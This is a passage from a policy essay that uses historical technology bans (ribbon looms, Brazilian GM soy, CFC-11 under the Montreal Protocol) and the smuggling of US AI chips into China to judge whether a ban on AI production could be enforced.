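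Mill owners seldom bought out their workers so directly. Desmet and colleagues intend the payment to represent any use of profits to overcome resistance, including poor relief funded by local taxes, private guards for the mills, lawsuits and lobbying for troops. The model therefore fits more cases, but the meaning of its second threshold is less clear. Unlike workers who accept compensation, those who face soldiers have not agreed to the change, and the cost of soldiers need not depend much on how much the workers stand to lose.

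### Evidence from England

Desmet and colleagues tested whether English cities had come to compete more. For each city with at least 5,000 people, they measured the radius within which other cities together had as many people as the city itself. The average radius fell from 93 km in 1400 to 70 km in 1600, 44 km in 1700 and 21 km in 1800. They also counted the people living in other cities within 20 km, about as far as a traveller could go and return in a day. The average rose from close to zero in 1600 to nearly 74,000 in 1800.

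The economists then compared patents in 38 English counties between 1690 and 1809. Counties whose cities faced more competition from other cities had more patents, even after adjusting for urban population. Total market size, which includes a city's own inhabitants, had either no clear link to patents or a link to slightly fewer. This fits the model, in which only customers elsewhere can end a guild's resistance.

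It still falls short of proof. A patent shows where someone invented a machine, not whether the local guild let anyone use it. Competition and invention may also have had a common cause. Manchester, Leeds, Birmingham and Sheffield grew quickly in the eighteenth century without guilds to restrict them, and their growth put more consumers within reach of other cities. The average distance didn't change between 1700 and 1750, then halved by 1800, when industrialisation was already under way. Desmet and colleagues rightly answer that industrialisation cannot explain the fall before 1750, but it could partly explain the later fall.

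The guilds also weakened because English courts and politicians, who had often protected established trades, increasingly sided with manufacturers. The Luddites were textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811, after the British government cut off trade with France, and stopped after it restored that trade in 1817. The timing fits the theory, but wage concessions, cheaper food and the army also helped end the violence.

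The economists set the model's parameters to match the date when English guilds began to block machines on a large scale. The model then predicted the timing of the Industrial Revolution fairly well, and predicted that Chinese guilds would hold out well into the twentieth century. Historians have proposed many other explanations, and two countries are too few to rule them out.

If the theory is right, distance will do little to protect a national ban on AI, because a developer can sell a model's answers to customers on another continent within seconds unless a government blocks the service. The guilds wanted mills banned to protect their members' wages, and a city that dropped its ban at least kept its trade. But a country that dropped an AI ban to keep up with its rivals might recover its market and still face the danger that led it to impose the ban, perhaps sooner.

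### The ribbon loom

The engine loom let one person weave up to sixteen ribbons at once. In 1604 the guilds of Leiden, in the Netherlands, asked their city government to ban the newly invented machine. Desmet and colleagues report that the city refused because it feared the industry would move to nearby Delft, where guilds were weaker. But Burghartz writes in *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus 1670–1810*, a history of early capitalism in Basel, Switzerland, that Dutch authorities did restrict the loom's use and strictly forbade its export.

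Emanuel Hoffmann broke the export ban in 1667 by smuggling a loom from Haarlem home to Basel. He persuaded the city council to permit it, and by 1670 other producers had copied him and 22 of the looms were in use. The Historisches Museum Basel, which dates the loom's arrival to about 1670, credits it with finally giving Basel's weavers an advantage over their French competitors.

Basel's guild weavers complained that year because they couldn't compete with the merchants who owned the looms, and because they feared that German states would shut out all Basel ribbons as shoddy goods. The council sided with the merchants, partly because they had offered to pay a new export tax on ribbons from the looms. In the two-city model the firms buy off the artisans, but in Basel the merchants offered the money to the government, and the disputes with the weavers went on for decades.

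By the 1680s Basel was no longer part of the Holy Roman Empire, the federation of mostly German states to its north, but it led the Empire's ribbon market. In 1685 the emperor banned the sale of engine-loom goods throughout the Empire. Hamburg had one of the looms burned in public, according to Karl Marx's *Capital* (1867).

Basel kept selling despite a ban on sales, which ought to work better against foreign producers than a ban on looms because it takes away their customers. In 1719 the braid weavers of Augsburg, a German city with its own ribbon trade, got the emperor to renew the ban. Basel's board of merchants warned that several thousand people in the city and the countryside would starve. Basel's diplomats achieved little at the imperial court in Vienna, but they then reached a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt that let Basel's merchants keep using the trade fair there, which was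 vital to them. Frankfurt presumably valued their business too, and so had less reason than Augsburg to want the ban enforced.

The bans ended piecemeal. According to Marx, Saxony, one of the larger German states, openly allowed the loom in 1765. By then Basel and Krefeld, a small town within two days' walk of Cologne, had long overtaken the Italian cities that used to lead the trade in mass-produced ribbons.

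The guilds survived their defeat. In his chapter on the loom in *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800*, edited by Epstein and Prak (2008), Ulrich Pfister found that guilds persisted and even multiplied as manufacturing expanded. They also helped the loom spread by passing on skills that its users needed, whatever their members thought of the loom.

The bans may also have gained the weavers some time. Basel got the loom more than 60 years after Leiden's guilds first objected to it, and 80 years passed between the emperor's first edict and Saxony's decision. New machines spread slowly then anyway, so the bans didn't cause all of the delay. People who want to pause AI would also value a delay, which they hope to use to make AI safer. But someone who steals a model's parameters can send them abroad over the internet, whereas Hoffmann had to move a large wooden machine across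 Europe.

### Printed cotton in France

In 1686 France banned importing printed cottons from India and printing cotton at home. The ban lasted until 1759, much longer than any other European country's (Crosby 2015). Historians have usually described it as protection for France's older textile trades, though Crosby disputes that it served this purpose throughout.

Many French cotton printers and merchants moved to Geneva and western Switzerland, where they opened large workshops. Basel had a printing industry from the 1720s, and smugglers carried printed cloth back into France. The ban was only one reason for the move. Burghartz links the printers' emigration to Louis XIV's decision in 1685 to withdraw French Protestants' right to worship freely. Some would have left even without the ban, but for the next seventy years they could not have practised their trade legally if they had come back.

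### Genetically modified soy in Brazil

Brazilian farmers defeated a ban much faster. In the 1990s the American company Monsanto developed a soybean that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. A farmer who plants it can spray the whole field while the crop is growing and kill only the weeds, which is cheaper and simpler than using several herbicides. Argentina approved the soybean in 1996, and within a few years nearly all Argentine soy was this type. Brazil's biosafety commission approved it in 1998, but a consumer group and Greenpeace persuaded a court to block commercial planting until its environmental effects had been studied.

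Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, shares a long border with Argentina. Farmers there smuggled in Argentine soybean seed, which they nicknamed "Maradona" after the footballer. They did not have to keep smuggling it, because a soybean's offspring closely resemble the parent plant and a farmer can save part of each harvest to sow the next year. In this respect the seed was more like an open-weight AI model than a loom, since a few illegal copies could supply everyone.

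The state government elected in 1998 wanted to make Rio Grande do Sul a zone free of genetically modified crops and tried to enforce the ban, but it failed. In the early 2000s, estimates of the banned soy's share of the state's crop ranged from about 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the source and the year. Nobody knew the exact figure because farmers had good reason to conceal what they were growing.

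President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office in January 2003, shortly before the harvest. His government could destroy most of the soy in one of Brazil's main farming states or let farmers sell an illegal crop. In March it issued a decree allowing them to sell that year's harvest for a limited time, but it insisted that the existing law would apply to later crops.

The government could not keep to that. In September, as the next planting season began, a second decree allowed farmers to sow the seed they had saved if they signed a declaration accepting responsibility. Another decree did the same in 2004. In March 2005 Brazil adopted a biosafety law that settled the soybean's legal status and set out how the authorities would decide on other genetically modified crops. Farmers had been growing Monsanto's soybean without paying for it, and from 2004 the company charged them a fee when they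 delivered their harvest.

The first decree probably made the second hard to avoid. A farmer who obeyed the law in 2002 had paid more to control weeds, then watched his neighbours sell their illegal soy with the government's permission, so he had little reason to obey again. As in the example of the ten firms and the overstretched agency, violators were safer because there were many of them, but Brazil's problem was more than a shortage of inspectors. To enforce the law, the government would have had to destroy the crops, and each additional violator made that more damaging to the state's economy.

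Argentina probably mattered more as a supplier than as a rival. Farmers in both countries sell on the world market, and no single farmer is large enough to affect the price, so a farmer in Rio Grande do Sul would save the same amount per hectare whether or not Argentines grew the new soybean. Argentina's larger harvests may have lowered the world price, though, and farms close to bankruptcy would then have needed the saving more.

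The pattern within Brazil suggests that access to seed mattered more than Argentine competition. Soybeans respond to day length, so breeders develop varieties for particular latitudes. Argentine varieties grew well in Rio Grande do Sul but poorly in the tropical centre-west. Farmers in the centre-west broke the ban much less, although they sold at the same world price and faced the same Argentine competition. If the same holds for AI, a government should worry about where its firms could obtain chips and model files, as well as how well foreign developers are doing.

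### Where local bans held

Some bans have lasted even though neighbouring countries allowed the banned technology. France has barred its farmers from growing genetically modified insect-resistant maize since 2008, apart from short gaps after court rulings, while farmers in Spain grow it legally. Very few French farmers have broken the ban. The maize pays for itself only where certain caterpillars are a serious pest, and many French buyers do not want genetically modified grain, so most farmers give up little by obeying.

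Basel, which had welcomed a smuggled loom, later enforced a ban against the owners of its ribbon firms. Under rules from 1655, merchants without guild training could not employ workers to dye silk. The ribbon firms objected that Basel's dyers could not make good versions of fashionable colours such as *ponceau*, a deep red. They had much of their yarn dyed in Zurich, Bern, northern Italy and even Holland. The council let some firms dye particular colours themselves, but in 1745, after further quarrels, it banned the firms from dyeing at all.

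That prohibition lasted. Burghartz found no more complaints from the second half of the century, and she thinks the dyers became better at meeting the firms' needs. The council let each master dyer employ more workers as demand grew, and the manufacturers had a say in the prices. The case is only a partial counterexample, because the rule restricted who could dye silk but not how they dyed it, so a ribbon firm could still get what it wanted by paying a local dyer. An AI production ban could also let firms use existing models or buy narrow systems, but it could not offer them a lawful supplier of the more powerful models it exists to prevent.

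Governments have also sustained bans by shielding firms from outside competition. With their rulers' protection, guilds in Austria, Württemberg and Bavaria blocked new techniques well into the nineteenth century, though their industries fell behind as a result. In the two-city model, a high enough tariff has the same effect as closing the road. An agreement on AI could try something similar with trade measures against countries that don't join.

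A country acting alone can protect only its home market in this way. Basel's ribbon makers depended on exports, and no Basel tariff could have made German customers pay more for handwoven ribbons. An American AI company under a ban would have the same problem with its European customers.

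## Ozone-depleting gases: a global production ban and its violation

A firm under a national ban can lose customers to producers abroad, but a ban that every country joins should remove that risk. Of all bans on industrial products, the Montreal Protocol comes closest to this, since every member of the United Nations has ratified it. Even so, factories in eastern China made thousands of tonnes of a prohibited gas for years before anyone abroad noticed.

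The treaty's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere. Sunlight breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation.

### How the treaty phased out CFCs

The 1987 agreement required countries only to halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when they required rich countries to end almost all production and consumption by January 1996. Developing countries had to freeze theirs in 1999, halve them by 2005, cut them by 85% by 2007 and end them by 2010.

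The protocol is mainly a production ban. It defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so it limits new supplies of the gas and lets people keep the refrigerators they already own. It also exempts feedstock, meaning gas that a factory converts into other chemicals.

To encourage countries to join, the parties stopped importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by proving that it kept to the limits. Each new party left the remaining non-parties with fewer customers and suppliers. This mattered to exporters like South Korea, which joined in 1992.

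Poorer countries also received money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund, set up in 1990, which covers the extra cost to firms of switching away from the old technology. In the two-city model, by contrast, firms pay artisans to accept a new one. In 1999 the fund agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC plants, in yearly instalments that depended on audits. It later added about $54 million to help Chinese foam makers stop using one gas, CFC-11. In November 2026, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund over the next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier budgets.

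### Smuggling in the 1990s

Because the timetable was staggered, smugglers could still get legally made CFCs. After 1995, American and European companies could make almost none, but factories in China and India could continue until 2010. Russia missed its deadline and kept producing until 2000.

Demand came largely from motorists. Tens of millions of American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and refilling one was cheaper than converting it to another gas. The United States also taxed CFCs, at $5.35 a pound in 1995, so a smuggler avoided about $177,000 in tax on a 15-tonne container. Officials in Miami ranked CFCs second to illegal drugs among smuggled goods by value.

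Smugglers often labelled new gas as recycled, which was still legal to import, and customs officers could not easily tell the two apart. Others declared that a cargo was passing through on its way to a permitted buyer, for instance in Latin America, then sold it locally, a practice known as *diversion*. High estimates put the worldwide illegal trade in the mid-1990s at 38,000 tonnes a year, worth about $500 million. That was perhaps a fifth of all trade in CFCs at the time, but less than 4% of the million or so tonnes produced worldwide in 1986, so smuggling slowed the phase-out but did not come close to reversing it.

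In 1997 the parties responded with an amendment requiring each country to license its imports and exports, so that officials could compare one country's records of a shipment with another's. Russia closed its plants after donor governments offered to help pay for the closures, and owners gradually scrapped their old cars. By 2006, estimates of the illegal trade had fallen to between 7,000 and 14,000 tonnes a year.

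### How scientists noticed new CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mostly to make insulating foam expand. Countries must report all CFC-11 production, and they had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks the gas, but those emissions should shrink as less of it remains in the foam.

Scientists can check the reports by measuring CFC-11 in the air. If nobody emitted any, its concentration would fall by about 2% a year as sunlight destroyed it. A slower fall means that CFC-11 is still being emitted, and researchers can calculate roughly how much. NOAA, the American government agency that runs one of the two main measurement networks, reports in its factsheet *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the concentration fell by 0.8% a year from 2002 to 2012 but by only 0.4% a year from 2015 to 2017.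 By then it should have been falling by 1.1% a year.

Stephen Montzka, a chemist at the agency, was presenting the slowdown at conferences by 2016, but he could not yet tell whether higher emissions or a change in air currents had caused it. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues concluded in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, after 2012. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by half, which suggested a northern source. Polluted air reaching Hawaii from eastern Asia had also begun to carry extra CFC-11 along with other industrial gases.

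Changes in the winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase, but the team's simulations reproduced the wider gap between the hemispheres only when emissions rose. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak twice as fast as it had ten years earlier. The remaining explanation was new production, which CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

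### Tracing the region and the firms

Scientists put the first monitoring stations in remote places to measure the background atmosphere rather than any particular country's pollution. Later stations were closer to industry. Two of these, on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan, recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from industrial areas, and the spikes grew after 2013.

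Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and their colleagues used weather data to work out where the polluted air came from. In May 2019 they reported that eastern China's emissions had risen by 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was 40 to 60% of the global increase. They found no increase from Japan or the Korean peninsula, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

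They were also lucky. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, members of the team write that they could not have traced the emissions if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south. The network did not cover India, Russia, South America or most of Africa in any detail. Even in eastern China, it could only narrow the source of emissions down to a province.

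Soon after Montzka's discovery, and before the emissions had been mapped, a campaign group called the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) used online trading sites to contact 25 Chinese companies that made foam or supplied its ingredients. Of the 21 that replied, 18 confirmed that they used CFC-11, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). They said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam.

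| What investigators established | When they published it | Time since emissions began to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody was probably making CFC-11 | May 2018 | over 5 years |
| 18 firms were using it | July 2018 | about 5½ years |
| Much of it came from eastern China | May 2019 | over 6 years |

Once the group knew to look, it found violators in less than two months. Most of the delay came earlier, while the evidence built up in the air and scientists ruled out other explanations. But the violators it found were mostly users of the gas, and neither the group nor the scientists identified the factories that made most of it.

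Local officials had already caught one of those factories in 2015, when, according to Caixin, they found that a company in Shandong had made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 in the year to October 2012. That is well within the 5,000-tonne margin of error in Montzka's estimate of the global increase. Atmospheric measurements could reveal many factories cheating at once, but a single plant of that size could have run for years without showing up in the global figures.

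### What China found and disputed

China's environment ministry searched 1,172 businesses in August 2018 and found CFC-11 at ten of them. It seized 178 tonnes of raw materials and about 130 tonnes of the gas, which was less than 2% of the extra amount eastern China was emitting each year. The government also counted 14 cases of illegal production between 2010 and mid-2018. It accepted that underground factories existed but denied that they could have caused emissions on the scale the scientists reported.

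The ministry found CFC-11 at fewer than 1% of the firms it searched, while 86% of the firms that answered the campaigners admitted using it. Neither figure is a good estimate for the whole industry. The campaigners did not pick firms at random, and traders who told them most of the industry used CFC-11 had some reason to make their own conduct look normal. The ministry's count is probably too low, because staff at a factory in Hebei said they received tips before inspections and hid their materials.

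Yao Bo of the China Meteorological Administration objected that the atmospheric evidence came from too few stations and that the estimate could be off by nearly half. Rigby's team had already given a margin of error almost that large, and even the bottom of its range was an increase of 4,000 tonnes a year.

Hu Jianxin of Peking University asked who could be using so much of the gas. Most CFC-11 stays in the foam, so factories must use far more than they emit. If only a tenth escapes, firms that emitted 7,000 tonnes a year must have used 70,000, more than China's entire production quota for HCFC-141b, the legal alternative. But *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) cites industry estimates that 4 to 10% escapes during production and another 17 to 50% when factories make the foam. On those figures, producers would have needed to make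 only about 13,000 to 34,000 tonnes a year. That is still a lot of gas to hide, but the Chinese foam market was large enough to use it.

### The decline after 2018

Although the ministry rejected the findings, it agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

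| | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7.2 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60% (±30 percentage points) of the global fall in emissions. Emissions had returned to their earlier levels before the end of 2019, so the pandemic did not cause the fall.

Montzka and colleagues attribute the fall to stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere. The timing makes it harder to tell how much the discovery contributed. Eastern China's emissions of two related gases, one an ingredient of CFC-11 and the other a usual by-product, began falling a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests production was already declining in 2017 or 2018, perhaps before Montzka published anything. China was carrying out broad environmental inspections at the time, which may have closed some plants. Publicity probably helped end the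 remaining production.

The damage was small. A UN-sponsored assessment found that the illegal emissions had most likely delayed the ozone layer's recovery by a year, according to The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is back on track, scientists say* (2023). Montzka and others had warned of a delay of up to a decade if the emissions continued. The delay could still grow by a few years, because the illegal foam holds an unknown amount of CFC-11 that will leak out for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes worldwide.

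### Emissions still unexplained

Nobody has identified the regions behind the rest of the CFC-11 increase. More recent research has found other gaps between what countries report and what is measured in the air, though not all of them involve broken rules.

The largest concerns HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a refrigerant. It does not destroy ozone, but the parties brought it under the treaty in 2016. Global emissions in 2023 were five times what countries had reported, and about 40% came from eastern China, according to TechRider.ro's *China susține că a redus emisiile unui superpoluant major*, which summarises Foreign Policy's reporting. Factories could destroy the gas for 30 to 60 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, yet they complain about the cost. The treaty requires them to destroy it only as far as is practicable, and China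 had not set binding standards or clear penalties, so factories may fail to meet even a very cheap obligation because nobody enforces it.

The feedstock exemption may be doing more harm than the illegal CFC-11 did. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of feedstock chemicals would escape and that factories would use less of them over time. Use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes, according to an April 2026 study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, those emissions could delay the mid-latitude ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* argues from a statistical model of the industry that some of this production may also be going unreported.

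More monitoring stations would help, but the parties have struggled to agree on them. At their November 2026 meeting, they asked for more research on HFC-23 but could not settle the arrangements for countries that would host new stations. Talks on better licensing and on illegal trade also ended without a decision.

### Why most producers complied and some foam makers did not

Most firms could give up CFCs and stay in business, unlike the honest firm in the two-firm market. A refrigerator maker could switch to another gas and still sell refrigerators, and the Multilateral Fund paid much of the cost of switching in poorer countries.

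The original producers were also few and large. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It could sell substitutes to the same customers, often at higher prices, so it gained if governments enforced the ban on its competitors. A company that large would have struggled to hide a CFC plant, and it had much more to lose from being caught than a small producer did.

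China had many foam makers, often small, that competed on price. Many had switched from CFC-11 to HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone, but these became scarcer when the treaty began restricting them in developing countries in 2013, at about the time the cheating began. Some foam makers may have gone back to CFC-11 instead of paying for the next generation of substitutes. As with the European carmakers, a stricter rule made cheating more profitable.

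Firms also had little fear of punishment. In a 2017 article, Shao Changying, an environmental official in Shandong, blamed the violations there on cheap production and the low risk of punishment. The plants were simple to build and easy to conceal, and sellers could find customers online. Traders told EIA they could also export the gas easily by mixing it into polyol, a liquid ingredient of foam. Customs officers would then have to test the liquid to find the gas.

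This evidence about motives comes from a few dozen firms and officials, and nobody has published the violators' accounts. Still, it fits the timing and the kind of firm involved. It also shows that an industry with a few large producers may not stay that way under a ban. When the big companies left, small workshops could replace them because CFC-11 is easy to make.

### How AI differs

A ban on AI production would also start with few producers. Small workshops replaced the big CFC producers, but they could not replace the chip factories, because advanced chips are among the hardest things to manufacture. The export controls in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would serve the same purpose as the ozone treaty's limits on trade with non-parties.

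The incentives are much less favourable to a ban on AI production. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food and warm buildings, which other gases could provide, but many customers for advanced AI want the capabilities the ban would forbid. Buying out the producers would also cost far more. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power alone are more than a thousand times what the Multilateral Fund will have for the next three years. Governments may also expect advanced AI to give them a military advantage, which none expected from CFC-11.

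The ozone treaty could also succeed despite slow detection. Scientists took more than five years to establish that someone was cheating, but the violation delayed the ozone layer's recovery by only about a year. At the pace of algorithmic progress assumed in the institute's draft, a model that a violator could barely build at the start would take less than 1% as much computation to build five years later. Supporters of an AI ban also fear that a single violation could do irreversible harm, in which case detecting it afterwards would not help.

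AI production also lacks the physical trace that exposed the CFC-11 producers. CFC-11 spreads around the world and stays in the air for about 50 years, so a station in Hawaii could detect emissions from Asia without any government's permission. Training a model uses electricity and gives off heat, but the heat disperses within hours. Satellites may still be able to spot a large data centre by its buildings and cooling equipment.

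## How restricted AI chips reach forbidden buyers

Training an AI model requires specialised chips, and the American restrictions on selling them to China are the largest test so far of whether a government can keep AI hardware from firms that want it. Smugglers have probably brought several hundred thousand restricted chips into China, but Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought many more if the sales had been legal.

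### What the United States restricted

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department set broad limits on sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the performance thresholds. A year later the department tightened the thresholds to cover those chips, and extended the rules to countries in the Middle East and to Chinese companies' operations abroad, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

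Nvidia then made the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth, equal to about 220,000 H100s in computing power, before the department restricted that chip too in April 2025. The department lifted the H20 restriction in July, but the Chinese government restricted H20 imports for its own reasons.

President Biden's administration tried to close the routes through other countries. In January 2025, days before it left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and was also meant to limit China's use of data centres abroad. President Trump's administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

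The controls on direct sales then loosened. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, in return for a 25% fee to the government. From January 2026 officials considered each application on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. Companies soon asked to sell China 3.4 million chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, and officials approved more than 879,000 of them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

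Few of those chips seem to have arrived. Nvidia had delivered no H200s by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

On 19 November 2026 the department tightened the controls again, outside China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also restricts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. So a Chinese company can't lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips, needs an American licence for the H200, and will soon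 struggle to rent either in bulk.

### How diversion works

Diversion begins with a company that may lawfully own the chips, such as a cloud provider in Southeast Asia. That company passes them to intermediaries, who hide their destination, and a dealer in China sells them to the final user. Chinese law doesn't forbid this last sale, so dealers can advertise. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

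The think tank considers two routes the most likely. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots of chips from resellers in various countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large numbers of chips directly from the manufacturers and forward only some of them. The cloud company is harder to expose because an inspector who visits will find a working data centre and has to work out that chips are missing.

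Suppliers can stop a diversion at the first purchase. In March 2026 American prosecutors accused Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of conspiring to send chips to China through invented buyers in Thailand. The three allegedly ordered 750 servers, the computers that hold the chips, for $170 million in October 2023. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that one company's compliance checks stopped that order and that a later order for 500 servers also failed.

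### The main cases

The largest prosecution concerns servers believed to come from Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw, a sales manager named Steven Chang and a contractor named Willy Sun with conspiring to send servers to China without licences. Sun pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is a fugitive, and Supermicro is not a defendant.

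A Southeast Asian company spent $2.5 billion on the servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often give that total as the size of the smuggling scheme. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China. They put a value on only part of the alleged diversion, at least $510 million worth in about three weeks of spring 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

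The case suggests that non-working dummy servers could fool an inspector who only counts boxes. In December 2025, a Commerce officer came to check servers that had allegedly already gone to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun lied to the officer and, according to the indictment, had helped fill a warehouse with the dummies.

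A second investigation may involve almost as much computing power, though it has produced no charges. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In November 2026 the department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

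Taiwan is prosecuting nine people over 74 servers that allegedly reached China and another 56 that its coast guard seized in May 2026. One defendant, an Nvidia manager, is the first Nvidia employee known to have been prosecuted over diversion. Nvidia says it found no sign that he knew of the scheme, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Taiwan doesn't yet have export rules that match the American ones, so prosecutors must rely on other offences such as forgery.

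Smaller cases have got further in court. In one, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100 chips reached China. Between Trump's return to office and November 2026, American authorities charged 17 people in six investigations.

Researchers using public records have found more cases, but on a much smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It could count only chips that the documents named, so these figures are almost certainly far too low and reveal little about the total. But the records show that public institutions, many with links to the Chinese defence industry,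 were willing to document their purchases.

Nvidia has less to gain from enforcement than DuPont did under the ozone treaty, because it earns the same from a chip that stays in Malaysia as from one that goes on to China. Its reasons to scrutinize customers are mostly legal and reputational. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on 1 December that the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness and do not regard it as a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

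### How many chips got through

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had obtained about 1.2 million more by buying chips legally or making its own. Smuggled chips would therefore account for about a third of China's computing power at the median, and from a fifth to well over half across the range.

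The group reached this figure by estimating the same flow twice, once as chips left legitimate trade and once as they went on sale in China. For the first estimate, it added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 of these and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so nine-tenths of the total comes from two cases that have not been to trial. If the Megaspeed case has an innocent explanation, the total falls to about 171,000.

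Epoch AI allowed for this by assuming that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then subtracted roughly another fifth for inaccurate reporting and scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

That last step matters most. The group assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the smuggling, so it multiplies the known amount by four. It has no direct evidence for the 25%, which it borrowed partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Working backwards from the median, the known cases must come to roughly 132,000 H100-equivalents after the discounts. Other detected shares would then give very different totals:

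| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

The main text gives the 90% range for this share as 10 to 80%, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%. The medians are almost identical, so the discrepancy barely affects the central estimate. It matters more at the low end, where the implied total differs by about a quarter.

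The 25% figure may be too low. Large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones, and catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments too. At 25%, about 400,000 H100-equivalents would have escaped notice, nearly three times the total in the Supermicro allegations. But 25% may also be too high, because officials had blocked shipments to the company at the centre of that case long before the public heard of it, and other investigations may still be secret.

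The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. The number of chips each dealer sells is much less certain, and the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 a year for a typical dealer. It then adds chips for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

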